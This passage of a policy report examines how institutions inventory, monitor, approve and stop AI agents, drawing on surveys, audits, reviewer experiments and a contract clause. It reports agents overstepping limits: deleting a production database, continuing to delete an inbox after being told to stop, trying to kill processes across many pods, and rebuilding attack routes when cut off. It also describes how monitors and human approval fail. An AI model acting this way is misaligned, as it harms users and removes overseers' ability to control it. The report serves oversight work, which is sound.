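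Netskope's *The Federal AI Security Playbook* (2026) reports from the same survey that only 31% of respondents had high or complete visibility into "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Just 13% applied security policy consistently across agents, applications and cloud services. Overall, 28% thought their security tools were ready for more AI, but only 9% of defence respondents did.

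The public page for Market Connections' survey report, *From Policy to Practice*, gives neither the question wording nor the recruitment method. One respondent may have taken "visibility" to mean that logs exist, while another may have taken it to mean that somebody reads them. Kovalsky presents the 11% as a share of agencies, but the respondents were individuals, and several may work for the same agency.

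Netskope benefits from low scores, and its playbook lists the company's own products after each of six security problems. Respondents have the opposite incentive, since poor visibility reflects badly on their work. The published figures don't show which bias is larger, but a large error would not change the main result. Even if the true share with good visibility into API traffic were twice the reported share, about half of the respondents would still lack it.

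A survey for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had similar results. ExecutiveBiz reports that, among more than 100 federal decision-makers, 58% said their agencies had deployed or were piloting agents, and 28% were highly confident of doing so securely. This is limited confirmation, because Market Connections helped run both surveys and Booz Allen sells services to the same agencies.

### Finding and counting agents

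Survey estimates of how many agencies use agents differ widely. In a survey by MeriTalk and the consultancy ICF, 45% of 100 federal IT decision-makers said their organisations used agents in at least one production or operational workflow. In another, sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, only 15% of more than 200 federal technology executives were implementing agents or had finished doing so, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). With samples of this size, chance could shift either figure by several points but would not normally produce a 30-point gap. A more likely explanation is that the surveys counted different things, since a single workflow is an easy threshold to meet.

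Private organisations also have trouble keeping track of their AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit body with corporate members, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. While 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, 82% had discovered agents they did not know about in the past year, so at least half were in both groups.

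The alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents overstates the survey answers, because respondents were reporting agents they had already discovered. Organisations that search carefully will also discover more agents than those that don't look. Still, the overlap gives good reason to distrust self-rated visibility, including in the federal survey. Respondents most often found the agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), so a search of purchasing records would probably miss many of them.

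### Watching and stopping them

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which covers the same survey, reports that 59% of organisations monitor their agents only periodically. Periodic checks may be enough to notice permissions growing over several months, but they would not have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. When an agent exceeds its scope, 11% of organisations block the action automatically, 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry.

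Only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. An unused agent can still have valid credentials, which a thief could use without disrupting any current service.

Monitoring is difficult even for companies that build the models. In October 2026, an outside review by METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Most institutions have fewer specialists to do this work. MeriTalk reports that Nitin Pillai, chief technology officer of the security company Appgate, told a conference in December that organisations often cannot disable a compromised agent quickly. Appgate is developing an automated kill switch, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

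### The 65% incident figure

In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident related to an AI agent in the past year. The alliance's announcement does not define an incident or explain how it recruited respondents. According to the announcement, every reported incident had a material business impact, which is odd because security teams usually deal with many harmless incidents. Respondents may have counted only the serious ones, or the questionnaire may have led them to report some harm.

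Reports of the figure also differ. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 61% of the organisations with incidents had data exposed, or about 40% of all respondents. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* instead reports that 65% of enterprises had an incident that led to data exposure, disruption and financial losses.

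The Cloud Security Alliance published a second survey the same month, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity. In this survey, a much lower share of respondents, 47%, reported a security incident involving an agent. "Security incident" is arguably a narrower term than "agent-related incident", and the two surveys may have had different kinds of respondents.

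Even a perfect measurement of the share of organisations that had an incident would not show how likely an agent is to cause one. Suppose an organisation's agents carry out *n* tasks a year and each task independently has the same probability *p* of causing an incident. If the chance of at least one incident in the year is 65%, the formula for repeated attacks gives a *p* of about 1.05 divided by *n*. Estimating *p* therefore requires the number of tasks, which the alliance's announcement does not include.

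The benefits office answers 400 messages a day, or about 100,000 in a working year. The table shows how many failures it should expect if its agent fails as often per task as the respondents' agents do, under three assumptions about their workload.

| Tasks per organisation per year | Incident rate that gives 65% | Incidents expected at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 950 tasks | 105 a year |
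| 100,000 | 1 in 95,000 tasks | About 1 a year |
| 10 million | 1 in 9.5 million tasks | About 1 in 95 years |

The share of organisations with an incident can also rise while agents become safer. If organisations gave their agents ten times as much work and each task became half as likely to go wrong, the share would rise from 65% to over 99%. An assessor can cite the survey to a manager who thinks such incidents never happen, but should not enter 65% as a likelihood in a risk register, which needs a rate per task or per agent for comparable work and permissions.

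### IBM's figures on missing access controls

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is the latest edition of an annual study by IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Ponemon interviewed more than 3,500 security and business leaders, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that they came from 602 organisations in 16 countries, and that all the organisations had suffered a data breach.

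IBM (2026) announced that more than 20% of surveyed organisations had reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13% in the previous edition. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 92% of these organisations lacked proper AI access controls, compared with 97% in IBM (2025). The 92% represents roughly 110 organisations or a few more, and it covers all kinds of AI, including chatbots that cannot take actions.

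An assessor can't judge whether access controls prevent breaches without knowing how common they are among organisations that had no AI breach. ASIS International gives a partial comparison, in which 40% of organisations said they used any access controls on AI models, so about 60% did not. The difference between 60% and 92% suggests that breaches are more common where controls are missing. But having no controls is not the same as lacking "proper" ones, and people who have just investigated a breach are more likely to call their controls inadequate. IBM also sells identity and access products, and its report page recommends tightly limited permissions for agents.

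### What official inventories record

US agencies must file an annual inventory of their AI uses, and they have no commercial interest in the results. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The two presumably used different versions of the 2024 inventory. Netskope's playbook gives the 105% figure but cites a FedScoop article with 70% in its title.

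These totals count uses of AI, including planned and retired ones, but do not show how many are agents. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field on the form. Agencies describe the problem the AI should solve and its outputs, name the vendor, and say whether the system handles personal information. No field records what permissions the AI has, which systems it can reach or how much it may do without approval. The guidance does not list the options for the "AI classification" field, but a label such as "agent" would not describe access. The most useful field for an assessor is probably the associated Authorization to Operate, because the authorisation file should describe the system's boundary and connections.

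Network agents are especially easy to overlook in the AI inventory. OMB lets agencies report twenty common uses of commercial AI collectively, including managing or implementing security controls, handling help desk tickets and generating code. An agency can therefore report an agent that rewrites firewall rules in the same entry as a malware scanner, unless it decides that the agent is high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

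For high-impact uses in operation, the form also has fields for testing, independent review, monitoring and fail-safes. Brookings found that more than 85% of these entries lacked some of the required information. A safeguard may exist even if its field is blank, and agencies had to file by January 2026, before the April deadline for the safeguards. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer considered high-impact in 2025. In more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

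### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, though the requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials could not determine why it had published none before, because documentation was missing and staff had left. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that an internal list from 2024 contained 21 uses, all of which officials described as decommissioned, paused or never deployed. An agency with such poor records would probably also struggle to find credentials left over from its retired tools.

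The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that the department lacked the required cybersecurity and governance controls to monitor its AI, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's cybersecurity work, says in GovCIO's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks* that many agencies don't fully understand their AI inventories. Officials told GAO in 2024 that they doubted their own totals, partly because vendors were adding AI to software the agencies already used.

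These findings mostly concern AI in general, and an audit of one department is weak evidence about another. They do support the vendors' surveys in showing that many institutions cannot produce a complete list of their AI systems. The audits and inventories offer much less evidence on what each agent can reach, so figures on that come mainly from commercially sponsored surveys. Auditors also lack widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in cyber attack or defence, according to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026. Its suggestions to policymakers include more research on managing agents' identities and a fallback without generative AI for critical security functions.

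### Testing readiness directly

An assessor can ask an institution to demonstrate these abilities rather than rate them. The security team provides its list of agents, and the assessor picks a few and asks staff to show every system each one can reach. Staff then shut off one agent in a test environment while somebody times them and then checks whether any of the agent's credentials still work.

The assessor can also estimate how many agents are missing from the list by comparing it with a second list from an independent source, such as network records of connections to model suppliers. Suppose the security team lists 40 agents, the network records show 30, and 20 appear on both. The team's list includes two thirds of the agents in the network records. If it also includes two thirds of all agents, the institution has about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 agents are on neither.

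Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. That assumption is optimistic here, because a script that one employee runs with a model on their own machine is likely to be missing from both lists. The true number of missing agents is therefore probably higher than the estimate.

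## Which actions an agent may take without approval

Once an institution knows what its agent can reach, it still has to decide what the agent may do alone. The usual safeguard for other kinds of action is a rule that names them and requires a person to approve each such action first. Approval protects people only if the reviewer has time to check each request and can recognise a bad one, and recent studies give reason to doubt both.

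### Four positions

The strictest position is that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) applies this to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. It argues that the risk to people grows as they give up more control, and it favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. This leaves open most practical decisions about which actions need approval, since an agent that needs approval for one action in a thousand is still semi-autonomous.

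A second position, taken in the joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies, is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. A third lets agents do more serious work if a person approves each consequential action. The fourth lets an agent act freely within tight permissions while the institution monitors it and checks its work afterwards.

The third position relies on reviewers paying attention, while the fourth relies on correctly set permissions and on staff reacting to the monitoring before the harm is done. An institution can apply different positions to different actions by the same agent.

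### Two federal officials disagree

Two US officials took opposite sides at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, as saying that his department no longer has the staff or contract support to keep a person in the loop. He wants agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework, a prior analysis of the networks, a buffer zone between internal and outside systems, and continuous monitoring. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he also said he would not give an agent his own privileges.

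Ajay Phogat, senior advisor to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, said that a person always has to be in the loop. He argued that AI already threatens defences that agencies had thought extremely secure. He also said that whoever hands over power remains responsible for the result, and compared doing so to giving a gun to a child. MeriTalk reports that he also wants to stop personal and law enforcement data from leaving agency networks through AI.

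A shortage of staff doesn't show that an agent is safe to act without approval, and could equally be a reason to give agents less to do. Phogat's argument also has a gap, because an agency is just as responsible when an official approves a harmful action without reading it. In the published accounts, neither official gave evidence on how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes.

Other departments are similarly divided. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, sees no option but to take people out of the loop in some uses. One of his agencies handles about 500,000 inspections a year, and he says people will always be the limiting factor if they stay in the loop. An official at the Department of Energy said at the same event that her organisation would never take people out.

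Based on Saini's figure, a single three-minute approval per inspection would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time staff, which is expensive but feasible for a national agency. Ten approvals per inspection would take about 150 staff, so the number of steps that need approval matters at least as much as the number of cases.

### Impact, likelihood and reversibility

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to apply safeguards to match. They call for a human checkpoint on actions such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

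Impact is the harm an action could do if it is wrong. It depends on the details of the request as well as on the tool. The same command may delete one temporary file or every file that matches a pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs). An automated check stopped it.

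Likelihood is the hardest of the three to estimate. A local trial can give a rough error rate for ordinary work, but if text from outsiders can trigger the action, it is safer to assume that someone will eventually trigger it.

How reversible an action is depends on who can undo it, how quickly, and how much money or effort that takes. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. A clinic can restore a cancelled appointment only until another patient takes the slot. Recovering PocketOS's database did not undo the 30-hour outage.

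The agencies give no formula for combining the ratings. If they were averaged, a low likelihood of error could offset a catastrophic severity, as can happen in a risk register. A sounder rule is to require approval for any action that is both severe and irreversible, however unlikely an error seems, or to deny the agent permission to take it. Minor, reversible actions can go ahead without approval, and the likelihood of error can be used to decide whether the remaining actions need it.

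The guidance also says that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. A hijacked agent could label a fraudulent payment as routine, and an agent that nobody has attacked may misjudge what its user would mind. Telling an agent to ask first does not enforce approval, because the model still has to interpret the instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

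The list of actions that need approval belongs in ordinary code between the agent and its tools. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out a sensible order for the checks. The code first blocks any action on a deny list, then allows any action on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person for approval, so a new tool that nobody has classified needs approval by default.

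Some products leave part of this decision to a second model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model checks risky actions against rules written by people and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

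An agent can also treat a human approval as covering more than the person agreed to. Each approval should cover one exact action, including the recipient and the content or amount, and the code should block the action if the agent changes any of these afterwards.

For the benefits-office agent, which answers email from the public, the classification might look like this. Every action leaves a technical record, so "logged" here means a clerk also reviews a sample.

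| Rule | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Sort messages into queues; draft replies | Errors are minor and staff can correct them |
| Free but logged | Look up the sender's own case record; send a fixed-template reply to the address on file | Harm is limited, but repeated errors need to come to light |
| Needs approval | Send a free-text reply about a claim; change a postal or email address | Nobody can recall a reply, and an outsider may have prompted the action |
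| Forbidden | Reset staff passwords; change bank details; open caseworkers' notes; delete logs | Harm could be severe, and the task does not require these actions |

The office relies on the address on file to keep replies from reaching strangers, so changing an address is more than a clerical task. "Forbidden" means that the agent lacks the permission, regardless of its instructions. The joint guidance would let a person approve a request to delete logs. The office can forbid deletion entirely without affecting its work, because answering email never requires deleting logs. Decisions that exercise a legal power stay with officials unless a statute clearly allows automation.

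### The approval load

With 400 messages a day and five actions per message, the agent takes 2,000 actions. Suppose 5% of them need approval and each approval takes three minutes:

2,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 300 minutes, or five hours

That is most of one clerk's working day. Approving every action would take 100 hours a day, the work of more than 13 clerks. The office could also limit each approval to ten seconds, so that 100 would take 17 minutes, but nobody can compare a reply with a case record that quickly.

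The calculation also assumes that the agent can answer about three quarters of the messages with templates or pass them to staff. If half the messages need a free-text reply, the load doubles to ten hours. An office should measure the share of messages that need free-text replies during its trial, before it promises that a person will check every one.

Most requests will be harmless. If one a week should be refused, the clerk will see 499 good requests for every bad one.

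### What older studies of automation found

People were poor at overseeing automated systems long before AI agents. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect the problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the situation when something goes wrong.

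*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentator's essay, recounts two experiments. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch for rare signals and found that their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour. In a flight simulation that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3%.

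The second experiment is relevant mainly to actions that never reach the approval queue. A clerk who expects every problem to appear in the queue may stop checking the logs and miss an error the office could otherwise have found.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on the systems more over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors.

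### How well people supervise agents

In the largest recent experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

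Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably explains much of the fall, but 17% is already very low, so sending people fewer requests would not raise the refusal rate enough.

Adding the testers' refusals to the automatic check would have raised the combined rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six commands that auto mode allowed.

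Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Each approval request described the action in plain language. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the user's request.

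Yan's figure depends partly on personal preference. Many people would welcome one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of these participants allowed it. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the actions. Two of the others, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling, are harder to excuse.

For a second group in the same experiment, a model screened the actions first. It correctly sent all seven questionable actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Even a filter that finds every questionable action is therefore of limited use if reviewers approve nearly half of them.

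A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Yan assigned some of this group's members after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than the other two. Participants in all three groups felt that they had a lot of control.

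Confidence was an equally poor guide in a laboratory study of 36 people with a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults that the available automatic checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 79% of the cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time and skill made a large difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Frequent use of AI agents did not help. Checking a letter is simpler than checking code, but if a proper check took the benefits clerk ten minutes, the daily approvals would take nearly 17 hours instead of five.

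Dissanayake and colleagues also found that a visible failure made people more careful only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one. When one correct task came in between, they caught one in eleven. The counts are small, but an office should not expect one visible failure to keep its reviewers alert.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real work. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the study had no direct measure of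 code quality to check this.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives another reason not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust. Participants said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

Nearly all of this research concerns programmers or simulated errands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on AI oversight for relying mostly on artificial tasks or conceptual argument. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules might do better than a hired tester. But the catch rates in these experiments range from 14% to about 60%, and none is high enough to rely on approval alone to prevent severe harm. If the benefits agent wrote five seriously wrong replies a week, a clerk who caught 60% of them would still send two.

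### Making approval more useful

Reviewers need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without its effect on the files. For instance, someone who approves a routine-looking installation script also approves whatever code is inside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user can recover from the action.

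Presenting an agent's work more clearly does not always help people judge it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

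Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Users evidently engage more with plans, though they may reject many of them because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger. The agent can also carry out an approved plan badly.

Confining an agent to a sandbox removes many approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction reported by Anthropic, but warns that the method works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

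Giving reviewers feedback takes little effort and looks promising. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Practice may explain part of the gain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation. Neither paper tests these measures.

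An office can measure how often its reviewers catch bad requests by planting some in the approval queue. The benefits office might add two a week, such as a reply that contains another claimant's details, and use code to block them from being sent. After six months it would have about 50 results. If the clerk had caught 20, the office would know that approval stops fewer than half of such errors, and could tighten the agent's permissions instead of relying on the clerk.

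### Cyber defence, where waiting can do harm

A delay in isolating an infected computer may let an attacker reach the rest of the network, whereas a late reply to a claimant is usually only a nuisance. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents took roughly 17,600 actions over several days and kept rebuilding their routes as defenders cut them off, according to FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. Spread evenly over three days, that is about four actions a minute, so a defender who needed three minutes to approve each response would fall behind.

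In its advice of 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) expects agents to become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders, and calls for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions, live monitoring, and the means to halt an agent and reverse its actions. The advice does not cover how to handle actions that are both high-impact and urgent. The Directorate's May test, which requires autonomous actions to be narrow, reversible and approved in advance, is easier to apply.

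Advance approval means that a person makes the decision calmly, before the attack. The decision comes down to comparing two harms. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that acting now prevents compared with waiting for approval, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose that a hospital's agent wants to disconnect an office laptop. Responding to a false alarm would waste an hour of somebody's work, while delaying the response to a genuine one would add 50 hours of cleanup. Acting immediately is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being genuine. For a server that nurses use to check which drugs to give, a false alarm could injure a patient, and no reasonable figure for *C* justifies automatic disconnection. The agent should call a person, and the ward needs a paper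 fallback in case that person disconnects the server.

*H* also depends on how long approval takes. Waiting does much less harm if an on-call engineer answers within two minutes than if the engineer reads the alert the next morning. A hospital with no engineers working at night therefore has a stronger case for letting its agent act then, but it also has nobody there to notice if the agent is wrong.

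An attacker who knows the rule can set off false alarms to make the agent disconnect the hospital's own computers. Capping the number of machines the agent may isolate in an hour limits the damage, as does having each disconnection expire after 30 minutes unless a person extends it. However, a real attacker may still be on the machine when it reconnects, so the hospital might reasonably leave machines disconnected if they hold sensitive data but provide no urgent service.

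### Widening an agent's freedom in stages

The joint guidance recommends graduated autonomy based on continuous evaluation, but it does not say which results should justify more freedom.

The FedScoop commentary proposes three levels for federal agencies. At the first, an agent only reads and advises. At the second, it takes reversible actions in a confined environment, with short-lived credentials and full logging. At the third, which requires an independent evaluation and tests of the agency's incident response, it can run code in live systems, change important records or write to outsiders without review. These levels are too coarse for the benefits office, because sending a claimant an automatic acknowledgement would be at the same level as running code on a live server. The office can do better by allowing one kind of action at a time to go ahead without approval.

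Suppose it wants to stop approving free-text replies that tell claimants which documents are missing.

1. **Write down the decision first.** The office records the current rule, what it will measure, the result it requires and who will decide. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.
2. **Measure errors independently.** A second person compares the agent's drafts with the case records without seeing what the clerk decided. The office also counts every attempt to exceed permissions, including those that the code blocked. It should not use the clerk's approval rate, since that can rise because the clerk has stopped reading.
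3. **Widen slowly.** If the office can tolerate a serious error in 1% of these replies, about 300 consecutive drafts without one would support the change. For 0.1% it needs about 3,000, or 30 working days at 100 drafts a day. The agent then sends these replies alone while a clerk reads one in ten.
4. **Withdraw quickly.** One disclosure to the wrong person, one use of a credential that nobody gave the agent, or one successful prompt injection returns the action to approval. So does any change that reopens the threat model.

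Where it can, the office should automate the withdrawal of an agent's freedom to act without approval. ASD's ACSC recommends using code to restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. Claude Code has a simple version of this. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns decisions to the user, or ends the program if no user is present. An unnecessary withdrawal takes some of the clerks' time, but leaving a faulty agent running usually does much more harm. A person should decide whether to restore the agent's freedom, after somebody has found the cause.

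Actions where a single error could put someone in danger, such as opening caseworkers' notes, should never reach the last stage.

Users also tend to give agents more freedom on their own initiative. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports from Anthropic's usage data that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), so some of them are replacing approval with active supervision. Because an institution cannot assume that all its staff will do this, it should set the approval mode centrally, which Claude Code allows administrators to do, and keep users from changing it.

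### Who must be able to stop the agent

Somebody must be able to stop the agent whenever it is running, without asking for permission. The FedScoop commentary *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* points out that a reviewer may lack the information, time or authority to challenge a system, and that someone must have the power to suspend it. In the benefits office, both the duty manager and the IT team should have this power, because a clerk is likely to notice a strange letter before an engineer sees a problem in the logs. The agent should not send anything at night if neither is working then.

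Staff need a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on it obeying a message. They need to be able to revoke its credentials, cut its connection to the model, and end any sub-agents or scheduled jobs it has started. They also need a list of the tasks it left half finished, because stopping a defensive agent that has just isolated twenty computers does not reconnect them.

Someone also needs to be responsible for answering the requests that the agent passes to a person. The software company ServiceNow warns in a FedScoop commentary, *AI agents are ready to act. Is government ready to let them?*, that an exception sent to an unattended queue remains unresolved. In an approval system, the backlog also pressures whoever eventually opens the queue to clear requests without reading them.

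The office should rehearse a timed shutdown before the agent goes live and after each major change, and the person who would be on duty should carry it out.

### Thresholds that nobody has agreed

No official body discussed here has set an error rate at which an agent may stop asking for approval. The agencies that issued the joint guidance have not defined "low-risk". There is also no agreed standard for how many bad requests a reviewer must catch, how many requests a reviewer can handle in a day, or how quickly an institution must be able to stop an agent. Claude Code's limits of three and 20 blocked actions are one company's product settings.

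*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. A certificate could make products easier to compare, but a benefits office would still have to decide how many wrong letters to accept, because that depends on who the claimants are and how a wrong letter would affect them.

Even the comparison to use is open to dispute. Anthropic describes its check's 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but arguably a step back for those who review each action carefully. An institution that wants to remove an approval step must therefore know how well its own staff perform that step now, and few will know until they test it. The official who accepts the risk should record the test result next to the error rate the institution will tolerate, so that later reviewers can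 see the basis for the decision.

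## What vendors must disclose and what contracts should require

An error rate that an office measures in its own trial applies only to the version of the model it tested. The office usually has no access to the model itself and can only send text to the vendor's servers and get text back. The vendor can change the model overnight without renaming the product. Having a copy of the model would not help much, because nobody can reliably predict from its billions of parameters how it will respond to a new email.

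The vendor is better placed than the buyer to know which model is in the product, when that model will change, which attacks have worked against it and what has gone wrong for other customers. The buyer learns most of this only from the vendor, which also wants to make a sale. Many vendors rent the model from another company, so they may not know these things themselves.

A vendor's documents can be honest and still do little to prove that a control works. The law firm Jones Walker points out that auditors have long distinguished between a control's design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness. If a vendor states in a brochure that payments wait for human approval, that describes the design. A buyer can check the implementation by requesting a payment in a test account and seeing whether the system holds it. The buyer needs records from months of use to find out whether the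 control keeps working. A contract can require the vendor to supply both the test account and the records.

### The US clause on language models

A new contract clause gives some US agencies a right to part of this information. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, issued clause 552.239-7001 on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. The clause is essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into regulation, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

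GSA's contracting officers must use the clause in new solicitations within its scope and may add it to existing contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out the general rule that a change to an existing contract needs "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return. An agency that bought an agent last year may therefore have to pay for these terms. Private utilities and hospitals can copy the clause but do not have to.

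GSA's AI contract clause applies if a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists agentic systems among the products covered. The clause does not apply to a contractor's internal use of AI or to products in which the language model is incidental.

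The second exclusion is a problem for agents. A vendor might call the language model in a malware scanner incidental, even if the model can disconnect computers from the network. The test depends on how important the model is to the product, so the clause may not cover a minor feature with broad permissions. An agency can avoid this dispute by stating in the order that the clause applies.

### What the clause gives a buyer

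MeriTalk reports that the system must offer "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. A vendor could argue that a pause button meets this requirement. A buyer that wants the system to wait for approval before taking particular actions should list those actions in the order.

If the system works through intermediate steps, such as searching for a record and calling a tool, the vendor must provide a summary of the steps the system records. The summary must be available in the user interface, if there is one, and through an administrative audit trail. For the benefits-office agent, it might show that the agent opened a case, drafted a reply and sent it. The vendor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning, but this matters little because such explanations are poor evidence. The more serious weakness is that the summary will contain little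 if the product records few steps. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further by requiring a summary of each decision point, the reasons for sending work to one model rather than another, and links to the sources used.

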